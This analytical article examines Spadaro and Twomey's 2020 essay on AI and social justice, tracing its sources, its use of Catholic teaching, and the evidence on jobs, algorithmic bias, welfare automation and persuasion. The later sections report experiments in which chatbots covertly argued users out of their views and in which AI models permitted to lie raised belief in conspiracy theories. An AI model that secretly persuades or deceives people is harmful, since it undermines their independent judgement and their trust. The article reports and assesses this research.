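# Antonio Spadaro and Paul Twomey's 2020 essay on artificial intelligence and social justice

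## The essay, its authors and the sources of its text

In January 2020 the Jesuit editor Antonio Spadaro and the internet-governance specialist Paul Twomey argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is a question of social justice, because the pursuit of the data it needs can lead to the manipulation and exploitation of the poor. They concluded that the Catholic Church should join the political debate about AI and bring its ethics to the people who build the systems. Their essay, "Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia sociale" (in English "Artificial Intelligence and Social Justice: A Challenge for the Church"), is eleven pages long. Much of its middle comes almost word for word from a policy paper that Twomey had written in 2018 for the governments of the G20 group of large economies.

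The essay first appeared in *La Civiltà Cattolica*, a journal that the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, publish in Rome every two weeks. Pope Pius IX asked the order to found it in 1850 (La Civiltà Cattolica, 2020), and its editors still speak of a special relationship with the pope. The Vatican's Secretariat of State, which handles the pope's political and diplomatic business, reviews each issue before printing. Passing this review means that the Vatican did not object to an article, but it does not make the article official Church teaching.

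Spadaro, a journalist and theologian, had edited the journal since 2011, according to the Italian newspaper article *La ribellione di papa Francesco alla retorica dell'apocalisse*. He was best known for a long interview with Pope Francis in 2013, and he had written a book on theology and the internet. In 2019 he and Thomas Banchoff, a political scientist, published an article on Chinese and Western views of AI and the human person. Twomey, an Australian, was a founding figure of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, and ran it from 2003 to 2009. By 2018 he was writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

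The Italian text occupies pages 121 to 131 of issue 4070, according to the bibliography of Piola (2021), *Rassegna bibliografica sulla morale sociale*. On Thursday 13 February, the newspaper Avvenire ran an article by Spadaro (2020), *La politica del coronavirus*, and announced issue 4072 for that weekend. The journal is fortnightly, which puts issue 4070 four weeks earlier, on Saturday 18 January. On the journal's website the same text has a different headline, *I poveri in un mondo dominato dai «big data»*. The English version, which the website God Gossip reproduces as *The poor in a world dominated by 'big data'*, has an identifier for March 2020. The journal later reprinted the essay in the ethics section of a collected volume on AI.

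### Four Catholic terms

Spadaro and Twomey assume their readers know the vocabulary of Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on economic and political life. Its usual starting point is *Rerum Novarum*, an 1891 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) that Amorós (2025) describes as Pope Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. Spadaro and Twomey place their appeal in that tradition, which implies a comparison between AI and the factory. The common good, a central standard of this teaching, means the social conditions that let all people and groups flourish. It is broader than total wealth or average welfare, since both can rise while some members of a society fall into hardship.

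Discernment is the Jesuit practice of weighing a choice through reflection and prayer before acting. Pope Francis had recently applied it to public questions in a speech to the staff of a periodical, which the Vatican (2019) published on 6 December. He said that society too must learn to recognise the voice of the Spirit and follow it over others. He added that this requires specialist knowledge and analysis as well as spiritual sensitivity, and he named AI's effect on society and work among the periodical's subjects. Francis thus presented the Church as needing experts to discern well, whereas Spadaro and Twomey mostly describe the Church offering discernment to the experts.

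### The argument in order

The essay opens with the change that AI is bringing to human experience, which most people mostly don't see. Spadaro and Twomey write that the balance of benefits and risks will depend on how clearly the makers of the technology see the common good and how well they understand human experience. Their claim about justice starts from machine learning's need for big data, meaning collections so large that drawing value or predictions from them takes special methods. They call the search for such data greedy and opaque. Borrowing a line from an article that Twomey and Michael Kelly had published in the journal in 2018, they use "the poor" to include also the people whom a data-dominated world leaves ignorant, naive and exploited.

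The opening pages also introduce the odd phrase "evangelisation of AI", which means bringing the Gospel and the Church's ethics to the people who build AI systems. The idea combines Pope Francis's advice to look at the world from its periphery with the practice of sixteenth-century Jesuits, who set out to influence the influential. The modern equivalent of the Jesuit method would be "sharing discernment with data scientists". The two approaches conflict somewhat, since data scientists are hardly on the periphery, and Spadaro and Twomey do not explain how to reconcile them.

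A short section then defines AI as the ability of a computer, or a computer-controlled robot, to do things that people associate with intelligent beings: reasoning, finding meaning, generalising and learning from experience. The definition is nearly identical to the Encyclopaedia Britannica's, though the authors do not cite it in their footnotes. They then describe a progression from basic machine learning to deep learning. "Basic machine learning" sorts data, builds a mathematical model from it and makes predictions about one task, which is why it is called "narrow AI". Image classification and face recognition are examples. Neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, pass data through layers of connections to recognise patterns. Deep learning joins many neural networks and trains them on huge amounts of data, so that they form their own representations of it.

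The essay's explanation of AI is adequate for a general reader but muddled in places. It describes basic machine learning first as hand-written software following specific instructions, which is ordinary programming, and then as making predictions without such instructions, which is what machine learning adds. Narrow AI means any system limited to particular tasks, rather than a step in a progression, and by 2020 the best image classifiers and face recognisers were themselves deep neural networks. Deep learning normally means one network with many layers, but the essay describes it as many networks.

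Spadaro and Twomey wrote almost three years before ChatGPT made chatbots a mass product. Their examples are systems that score, sort and select, used in credit ratings, predictive policing, court sentencing and the choice of news. Automatic translation is the closest they come to discussing a machine that produces language.

After the definition, the essay describes the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and safer workplaces, and then three problems of justice: the effect on jobs, bias in code, and the further marginalisation of vulnerable people. The section "The struggle for the truth" argues, more philosophically, that whoever owns an AI system chooses which questions it answers and controls the data behind the answers, and so becomes the "arbiter of truth" for its users. The next section, on governments, summarises the OECD Principles, a set of five principles and five policy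 recommendations that governments agreed in May 2019 and the G20 drew on that June. The final section, "Evangelizing AI?", argues that the hundreds of thousands of people it estimates design systems, write code and process data will decide how far AI meets ethical standards. The essay closes with *Rerum Novarum*, social justice and the need for discernment.

### The 2018 brief behind the text

The older paper is Twomey's *Building on the Hamburg Statement and The G20 Roadmap For Digitalization* (2018), a brief for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. Its main text proposes rules for data collection and AI in the workplace. The matching passages are in a nine-page appendix on the problems those rules are meant to address. Twomey wrote there that "Code is written by humans and its complexity can accentuate the flaws", and the English essay has "Code is written by human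 beings. Its complexity can therefore accentuate the defects". Other sentences match exactly, including the one in which Twomey holds humans accountable for what algorithmic decision-making produces.

| Passage in the 2018 brief | What changes in the essay |
|---|---|
| Algorithms shape rights and opportunities unseen by most people | "Algorithms" become AI, and the reference to the workplace goes |
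| Benefits of AI | Two authors of a study by the consultancy Accenture become "scholars"; less pollution and waste join the list |
| Effect on jobs | A long quotation from the McKinsey Global Institute becomes the essay's own prose, with a footnote |
| Bias | Two sources of distortion (coding and data) become four, now including the commercial and political interests that frame the problem |
| Marginalisation | The same quotation from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, minus the words "Across the country" |
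| Human accountability | The same verdict, plus a remark that some deep learning is starting to test the limits of human responsibility |
| Stephen Hawking's warning | Two quotations, which the brief takes from news reports of 2017 and 2014, become one, with a single reference to 2014 |

Some of these edits alter the evidence a little. Omitting "Across the country" makes a finding about the United States seem to apply to the poor everywhere. The essay presents the Hawking quotation as one continuous statement, but he never made it in that form.

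None of the essay's 22 footnotes cites the brief. Policy writers often reuse their own work, and Twomey was free to do so, but the missing reference keeps readers from knowing that he had gathered the material on jobs and bias to persuade ministers to adopt workplace rules, with no thought of the Church. It also hides the fact that the material was ageing. The latest dated item in the brief's bibliography is an issue of The Economist from 31 March 2018, almost two years before the essay came out. The journal's summary describes Spadaro as "accompanied in the writing" by Twomey, which understates Twomey's share.

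The essay adds the call for Catholic involvement, the discussion of evangelising AI, the definition of AI and most of the section on truth to the material in the brief. The OECD and G20 principles are also new, because governments agreed them a year after the brief. Roughly, the diagnosis of social harm dates from 2018 and the Catholic response was added in 2020. The text does not establish who drafted what, and the Catholic response may not be Spadaro's work alone, since Twomey had already written for the journal on the ethics of big data.

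The essay was most likely drafted in English, translated into Italian and edited, and then partly translated back into English. The English text repeats a misspelling from the brief, "Seve Lohr" for the journalist Steve Lohr, where the Italian prints only "S. Lohr", so it must go back at least in part to an English draft. Yet it also calls Eubanks a "politician", an easy misreading of the Italian *politologa* ("political scientist"), and cites a book by the physicist Max Tegmark in its Italian edition.

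That history bears on one change of substance, the loss of Indigenous peoples from the argument. The brief warns twice about harm to "the poor, the indigenous and the vulnerable". In the essay, the middle group becomes *indigenti*, people in need, in the Italian and "the needy" in the English. This is probably a translation slip, since the Italian for indigenous people is *indigeni*, which differs by one letter. The new list is also repetitive, because "the poor" and "the needy" are practically the same people, and the footnote still points to a report on discrimination and data sovereignty in Canada, where Indigenous peoples' control of their own data is a current issue. The Italian has other slips of this sort. For example, the brief calls McKinsey's forecast "mid-way", meaning between the extremes, but the Italian makes it a medium-term forecast. Still, an editor could have chosen the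 broader word on purpose, and no draft is available to settle the question.

### How much Catholic social teaching the essay uses

Spadaro and Twomey appeal to Catholic social teaching but name few of its principles. The Vatican's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* lists five: the common good, the universal destination of goods (the earth's goods are meant for everyone), subsidiarity (larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves), solidarity and social justice. Spadaro and Twomey invoke social justice throughout and the common good once, in the first paragraph. They do not name the other three in either language. They also do not use the phrase "preferential option for the poor", the principle that the needs of the poor come first when judging a society, although concern for the poor runs through the whole essay.

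Subsidiarity and the universal destination of goods are among the principles that the eleven-page essay does not name, although a writer can apply a principle without naming it. Subsidiarity bears on whether companies, states or local communities should control an AI system, and the universal destination of goods bears on who may own the data. The essay could have built on two passages in the secular brief, which argued that rules for AI must express the interests of the community as well as the rights of individuals, and quoted a trade union federation on human dignity. The essay leaves out both passages, so the brief is closer to Catholic social teaching on community interests and human dignity.

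Other Catholic writing of the same months was more explicit. Julio Martínez's article for the journal, *Rivisitare il bene comune nell'era digitale* (2020), used the common good as its main standard for politics and the economy in a technological age, and explained it in terms of inclusion, justice as participation, subsidiarity and a "culture of encounter". Pope Francis described AI as central to an epochal change in a speech that the Vatican (2020) published on 28 February. The National Catholic Reporter reported that he named dignity, justice, subsidiarity and solidarity as the values that ethical standards for the technology should protect.

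## The poor, work and biased decisions

Spadaro and Twomey base their case for treating AI as a question of social justice on four claims: people who do not understand the data economy now belong among the poor, AI will displace workers, bias in algorithms is inevitable, and linked computer systems further marginalize vulnerable people. They state each claim briefly and put most of the support in footnotes.

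### Who counts as poor

The essay extends the definition of the poor to include "the ignorant, the naive and the exploited", in the wording of the English text on God Gossip. This definition comes from Kelly and Twomey's 2018 article *I "Big data" e le sfide etiche* ("Big data and ethical challenges"). They wrote it as the European Union's data protection law took effect and just after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

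In the abstract published by La Civiltà Cattolica, Spadaro and Twomey argue that people who exchange personal data for free online services, without fully realising it, lack the price that normally shows a buyer what something is worth. They therefore can't work out what they are giving up, which Spadaro and Twomey say also weakens competition law. Almost every service can truthfully claim that its users accepted the terms, but few spell out that they will sell the users' data "directly or indirectly" to advertisers and data aggregators in return for free use. Spadaro and Twomey expected the next billion internet users to come from the developing world and to be mostly religious, so they thought the Church should worry about how little the poor understood of the exchange.

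This is a good account of what people give up without knowing it, but that is different from poverty. A surgeon who accepts every privacy policy unread is naive about data but has plenty of money. A street vendor may know exactly what her phone collects and use the free app anyway because she can't afford another. Read literally, the definition would make the surgeon poor, along with nearly everyone else. The bibliography of Twomey's 2018 brief lists an experiment in which Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause.

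This breadth matters because Catholic teaching's preferential option for the poor gives no guidance if everybody qualifies. In April 2018, Twomey told the Jesuit magazine *America* that the option now "includes the digital naïve, ignorant and excluded" (McDermott, 2018). The essay has "exploited" instead of "excluded", and the two words describe different people. Someone with no internet connection gives no data to a free service, but may lose a benefit when the application form moves online. Burke, Contino and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility and Flourishing*, a working paper from a Cambridge research institute, still count billions of people without broadband.

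A narrower reading works better, in which ignorance of data makes poverty worse when a person can't absorb the resulting loss. A surgeon who is refused a loan because of a faulty credit profile can hire a lawyer or try another bank, but a tenant living on benefits usually can't. On this reading, the rich, naive user is wronged without being poor, and the Church can still give priority to the poor as a distinct group. Spadaro and Twomey don't draw this distinction, though most of their examples fit it.

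### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

The essay's discussion of work begins with the most quoted figure in the debate, an estimate that 47% of US jobs were "at risk" of automation in the next 20 years. In Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), the figure is the share of American workers who in 2010 were in occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 0.7, a narrower measure than that description suggests. To estimate these probabilities, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to mark 70 occupations 1 or 0, according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job if it had enough data. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce the marks from nine traits of each occupation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate a probability for all 702 occupations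 in their data.

The model matched the hand-made marks well, which shows that the experts had judged consistently but not that they had judged correctly, since nobody yet knew which jobs machines would take. Frey and Osborne also acknowledged, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." That would depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance, which they left out. Their horizon was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", which Spadaro and Twomey give as a definite 20.

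Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn answered with a much lower estimate in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that a "high-risk" occupation often contains many tasks that are hard to automate. One bookkeeper mostly enters figures, while another spends half the week talking to clients. After allowing for such differences, they found that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. A later OECD working paper gave an estimate between the two. According to a summary on the Center for Jobs website, it put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk and another 32% at somewhat lower risk. All these figures describe what technology could do and are not forecasts of unemployment.

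Spadaro and Twomey mention the "further study and debate" without giving the lower numbers. More surprisingly, they leave out the finding that would have most helped their argument about justice: both sides agreed on who was most exposed, despite disagreeing about the size of the problem. Frey and Osborne found that the risk was highest in occupations with low pay and little formal education. ZEW's *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, a notice from the institute behind the 9% estimate, also reports stronger pressure on low-qualified workers.

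As a middle position, the essay cites a 2017 estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, that 75 million to 375 million workers (3% to 14% of the world's workforce) would have to change occupational category by 2030. A cashier might become a care worker, for example, and McKinsey thought such changes would be hard even if there was enough work for everyone. The longer quotation in Twomey's brief includes McKinsey's point, omitted from the essay, that automation would affect advanced economies more than developing ones because higher wages give employers more reason to automate. Low-paid workers are the most exposed within a rich country, but McKinsey's reasoning implies that the poorest countries would be less affected, which complicates the essay's picture.

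Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows displacement in particular jobs, on a scale far below 47%. Call centres are a good test because Frey and Osborne had put telemarketers in the high-risk group and chatbots now do much of what a call-centre worker does. Call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The 70 quarterly readings since 2009 show year-on-year falls only in the last eight quarters. The firm describes call centres as one of the most reliable routes into formal office work in middle- and lower-income countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

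The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries, has not followed the trend. In *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026), Ayeng reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time workers in contact centres and business processing, up 4%. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), J. C. Punongbayan gives about 1.9 million workers for the broader outsourcing industry in 2025 and says it is still growing, though he sees a problem with entry-level openings.

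These figures can all be right. The Philippine totals include back-office work as well as calls, and a country can gain workers in a shrinking world market if companies move jobs there. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI may be encouraging such moves by lowering language barriers, which makes it easier for companies to hire abroad. An earlier study that Fortune cites found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If Harrington is right, AI could eliminate a call-centre job in Ohio and create one in Manila, at least until software can do the Manila job too.

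Broader figures also suggest gradual pressure on jobs. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034, after 13% in the previous decade, while customer service jobs decline, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025). *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* ("New recruits and call centres are at risk"), a Korean news report by 이 (2026), describes a Goldman Sachs study from August. The bank found that job growth had slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, above all in Germany, Australia and the United States, with call centres and entry-level jobs hit hardest. Central banks were raising interest rates sharply at the same time, so AI may not explain all of the slowdown.

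Spadaro and Twomey were right that AI would displace workers. Their claim that it would affect the employment of "billions" goes well beyond their sources, and the date in McKinsey's forecast is still more than three years away. The loss of entry-level jobs that lead into office work is a more specific injustice than any the essay forecasts, and it harms people who are poor in the ordinary sense.

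### Is bias inevitable?

Spadaro and Twomey write, "Preconceptions and bias in writing algorithms are inevitable". Twomey's brief introduces the same claim with "As Airbnb says" and cites a design guide from the holiday-rental company. The essay omits this attribution, so a company's advice to designers reads like an established result.

The claim is plausible if it means that every system embodies someone's choices. Burke and colleagues list several ways this happens. A face-recognition system trained mostly on light-skinned faces may do badly on darker ones. A credit model built around income and employment status can shut out people who are already poor. Designers who tune a system only for overall accuracy may make it less fair. It doesn't follow that every system discriminates, or that all are equally bad. The best-known dispute on the subject also shows a kind of unfairness that has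 little to do with anyone's preconceptions.

In 2016 four journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them police had charged with new offences within two years. McDermott quotes their verdict that the program was only "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". Although the questionnaire behind the score did not ask about race, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black people as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white people.

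Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. Those rates were similar in ProPublica's data, where 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend. Northpointe concluded that the program was fair.

Both sets of figures were correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved that such measures of fairness generally conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other. An invented example shows why. A tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In each group, it flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of those it flags reoffend.

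| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. Yet a person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get one as such a person in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

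false-alarm rate = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *c* and *v* are equal for both groups, the group with the higher *p* always has a higher false alarm rate, unless the tool makes no false alarms. Flagging 32 of the 80 non-reoffenders in group B would equalize the rates, but then only 12 of the 44 people flagged in that group, or 27%, would reoffend, so a flag would mean something different in each group.

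The calculation doesn't depend on any programmer's prejudice. This is a problem for Spadaro and Twomey, who trace bias mainly to human defects in writing code and propose to improve the people who write it. Twomey had claimed more bluntly to McDermott that "twentysomething male gamers" write 90% of the world's algorithms, a figure for which the article gives no source. A more diverse and more virtuous team would still have to choose between the two kinds of fairness. Putting the vulnerable first would presumably mean giving heavy weight to false alarms, since they fall on people who would have done nothing wrong, but the essay doesn't help the data scientist choose.

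The share that "reoffends" is also uncertain, because ProPublica and Northpointe could only count recorded offences. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look more dangerous in the data. Twomey's brief quotes a county official making the same point about child abuse, "Who we investigate is not a function of who abuses," since investigations depend on whom people report. The essay mentions bias in data collection but leaves out this example, the clearest in the brief.

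The English text also misplaces the footnote to the essay's best evidence, ProPublica's study. The footnote follows the claim that well-written algorithms "can be more impartial" than people, which the study does not support. The Italian text from La Civiltà Cattolica and the brief both attach it to a remark about algorithms and prison.

### Linked systems and the people they miss

Spadaro and Twomey's last claim is that big data and AI tend toward profiling and "limited proof decisions", and so marginalise the poor further. Twomey's brief explains how this happens better than the essay does. He wrote that AI deals in probabilities and so handles unusual cases badly, and that "the outlier problem has real human costs". He thought no programmer sets out to make life harder for the poor. Each system serves a narrow goal that suits the majority, and the damage comes when several of them act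 on the same person. For instance, an employer's software might favour applicants who live near the workplace because they tend to stay longer, and so reject people who can only afford housing far away. The essay drops the explanation and the example and relies on its long quotation from Virginia Eubanks.

Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) examines three American cases. Indiana handed much of its welfare administration to contractors and replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online forms. A missing document or signature could count as a "failure to cooperate". The state denied more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three. Los Angeles scored homeless people by vulnerability to decide who should get housing, and kept their answers to intimate questions in a shared database. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, used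 public records to predict which children reported to its hotline were in danger. Those records contain far more about families who use public services than about families who pay for private ones.

She interviewed benefit claimants, caseworkers and officials, and compared their accounts with the history of American poor relief. This method is good at showing, step by step, how a system harms people its managers never meet. It can't show how common the harm is or how much of it the software caused. Indiana, for example, changed its staff, contractors and computers at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

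Australia's "Robodebt" scheme offers firmer evidence, because a court and a royal commission examined it. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings benefit recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Where the two didn't match, it spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The averaging gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden earnings. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

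The government conceded in court in November 2019, two months before the essay appeared, that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021 the Federal Court put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

Robodebt fits the essay's claim closely. The scheme linked two databases and used limited proof to judge people with little money and irregular work. But it used no machine learning, only division by 26. Better-formed programmers would not have prevented it either, since ministers and senior officials chose the method and kept it going despite warnings that it was unlawful. The injustice came from a decision to make poor people prove their innocence. A government could do the same with paper files, though more slowly and to fewer people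 at a time.

In the brief, Twomey wrote that the best child-welfare tools, after wide academic and community scrutiny, can be "more comprehensive and objective" than people making decisions under stress. Spadaro and Twomey reduced this counterargument to a general remark about impartial algorithms. Twomey's footnote points to Allegheny County, the place Eubanks criticises, so his sources for the benefits and the harms partly concern the same program.

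Later research on that program complicates both views. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the rates at which it investigated black and white children's cases would have differed by 20 percentage points. Call screeners, who saw the score but could overrule it, reduced the gap to 9 points. By this measure, the screeners were fairer than the algorithm alone, even though the tool had received more public scrutiny than most.

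## Who holds power over AI, and what the essay proposes

The call screeners in Allegheny County could see the algorithm's score and overrule it. Spadaro and Twomey worry more about people who can do neither and who accept what an AI system tells them as fact. They call whoever controls such a system an "arbiter of truth". As remedies, they propose public rules for AI and a religious and ethical mission to the people who build it.

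### Arbiters of truth

The company that chooses the question an AI system answers usually also controls the training data, and it alone knows what the data represent. Trade secrets and opaque code keep outsiders from checking the answers, and users find it easier to follow the advice than to resist it. Spadaro and Twomey argue that the purposes of these systems, which they expect to be utility and profit, come to define over time what a society finds important and acceptable.

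For example, a lender can train a system to predict which applicants will repay, or which will earn it the most money. Someone who always pays late and always pays the fee scores badly on the first prediction and well on the second. Applicants see only a yes or a no, so they can't tell which prediction the lender used. The two predictions can both be accurate, and the lender chooses which one counts. "Arbiter of truth" is a rather grand name for that power. The phrase fits better where one system decides and nobody else has the data, as in a welfare office, than where a user can ask a rival chatbot the same question.

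The essay is inconsistent about who holds power over AI. In the English text on God Gossip, the arbiters are the "creators of AI systems" in the opening pages and "AI owners" in the section on truth. In the passage on bias, "tremendous power" goes "to those who write it". The Italian text has the same shifts, so the translation did not introduce them.

Owners and programmers are mostly different people. A junior engineer at a large company doesn't choose the product, and the company's biggest shareholder may never have written code. If owners hold the power, the natural remedies are regulation, competition law and perhaps changes in ownership, whereas programmers' education and conscience matter more if programmers hold it. Twomey had made complaints of both kinds to McDermott in 2018. He said that there were "no adults in the room" at many technology companies and that most programmers wouldn't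 know who Aristotle was. He also said that private companies were now settling questions of fairness that political systems had spent 200 years working out. Educating programmers better would not resolve this second complaint, because it is about owners. Posada (2020), in *The Future of Work Is Here*, a commentary on AI and labour, concludes that the central question is who will own these systems and have a say in running them.

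### Where the warnings come from

Much of the section on truth comes from a single collection of opinions. In the summer of 2016, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts and interested members of the public whether algorithms would do more good than harm. Rainie and Anderson published the answers in *Code-Dependent* in February 2017.

One respondent was Bart Knijnenburg, who studies human-centred computing at Clemson University. Elon University's *NPR, other media feature Imagining the Internet Center report* gives his sentence in full. He feared that people would find it too convenient to follow an algorithm's advice, "turning these algorithms into self-fulfilling prophecies and users into zombies". Spadaro and Twomey have nearly the same sentence, with the same parenthesis in the middle, but without quotation marks or his name. They also drop his condition, "unless we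 tune our algorithms for self-actualization", meaning to help people become what they want to be. Without that condition, his warning about a design choice becomes a prediction. The omission weakens their own case, since a danger that designers can avoid is a good reason to talk to designers.

The essay also quotes a sentence saying that AI can shape people's decisions without their knowledge and gives those who control the algorithms "an unfair position of power". Its footnote, "Ibid.", credits this to Virginia Eubanks's book, but the sentence comes from Mary K. Pratt, a freelance journalist whose answer appears on the Pew Research Center website. Pratt wrote "algorithms", which the essay changes to "AI". The wrong credit makes a journalist's opinion seem to carry the authority of a scholar's fieldwork. An editor may have lost a footnote in between, which would leave "Ibid." pointing at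 the wrong work.

A third passage, the essay's last footnote, states that Pew Research Center's research "has shown" that developers write algorithms mainly for efficiency and profit and treat people as a mere input. Pew attributed this view to some of its respondents. It had invited nearly 8,000 people and encouraged them to pass the link on, and 1,302 replied. Pew warned that results from this non-random sample apply only to the respondents themselves. They were also evenly split, with 38% expecting more good than harm, 37% more harm than good, and 25% about equal amounts. The word "arbiters" also has a parallel there, in a line quoted by WVTF's *Will Algorithms Erode Our Decision-Making Skills?* (2017), "Algorithms are the new arbiters of human decision-making", though this may be coincidence.

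The spliced quotation from Stephen Hawking also concerns power. In the first half, from 2017, Hawking warns of "new ways for the few to oppress the many". In the second, from 2014, he imagines AI redesigning itself and leaving humans behind. The first danger is that some people will have too much control over others, and the second is that nobody will control the machine. The Italian text joins them with an added "or", so they read as one thought. Rules for owners would help with the first danger but might do nothing about the second.

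### Influence that people don't notice

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a direct test of Pratt's claim about hidden influence. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary one and then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive one.

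Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. On this evidence, covert persuasion by a chatbot is weak, at least when the chatbot has to wait for the topic to come up. A one-point shift could still decide a close vote if a company pushed all its users the same way. The experiment also did not cover the systems that Spadaro and Twomey mostly had in mind, which choose what news a person sees.

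*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on open argument, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

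The AI seems to win by writing more, about 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims.

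Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such results have not carried over into the real world, where people rarely sit through 15 minutes of argument without being paid.

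The experiments support the claim about arbiters better than the claim about secrecy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Spadaro and Twomey don't distinguish them. But inspection protects people only if they can spot a false reason, and people in the experiments mostly couldn't. The accuracy of an AI's claims then depends on whoever trains and instructs it.

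In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with AI models. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its power to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues also conclude that even if both sides of a political contest have equal access to the best AI, its suppliers gain leverage by deciding which positions it will argue for. These suppliers are the "AI owners" in the essay's middle section.

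### Who answers for a decision

Spadaro and Twomey call it a "grave error" to see AI as separate from the people who build it, feed it data and interpret its results. They say people must answer for what it produces. To explain why, the brief quotes Lorena Jaume-Palasí and Matthias Spielkamp of the research group AlgorithmWatch at length. An algorithm finds patterns, which are only statements of probability. A person has to interpret the pattern and act on it, so the machine bears no causal responsibility.

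Spadaro and Twomey then add that some deep learning machines "are starting to challenge the boundaries of human responsibility", citing Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in a footnote. They don't explain how both statements can be true.

Someone can be answerable for what a machine does even when it surprises everyone who worked on it, as long as blame and liability are separate and the law has settled in advance who is liable. People usually blame someone only for what that person could have foreseen or prevented. Deep learning weakens blame in this sense, because even the designers often can't explain why a network gave a particular answer. Liability doesn't require foresight. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if nobody was careless.

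The essay refers only to "humans", while the brief names the "people and corporations who design and deploy AI systems" and calls for AI to keep the legal status of a tool. This matters because Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp count even the user of a personalised news feed among those who shape the algorithm. If responsibility is spread that widely, an injured person may have nobody to sue.

### The first remedy: public rules

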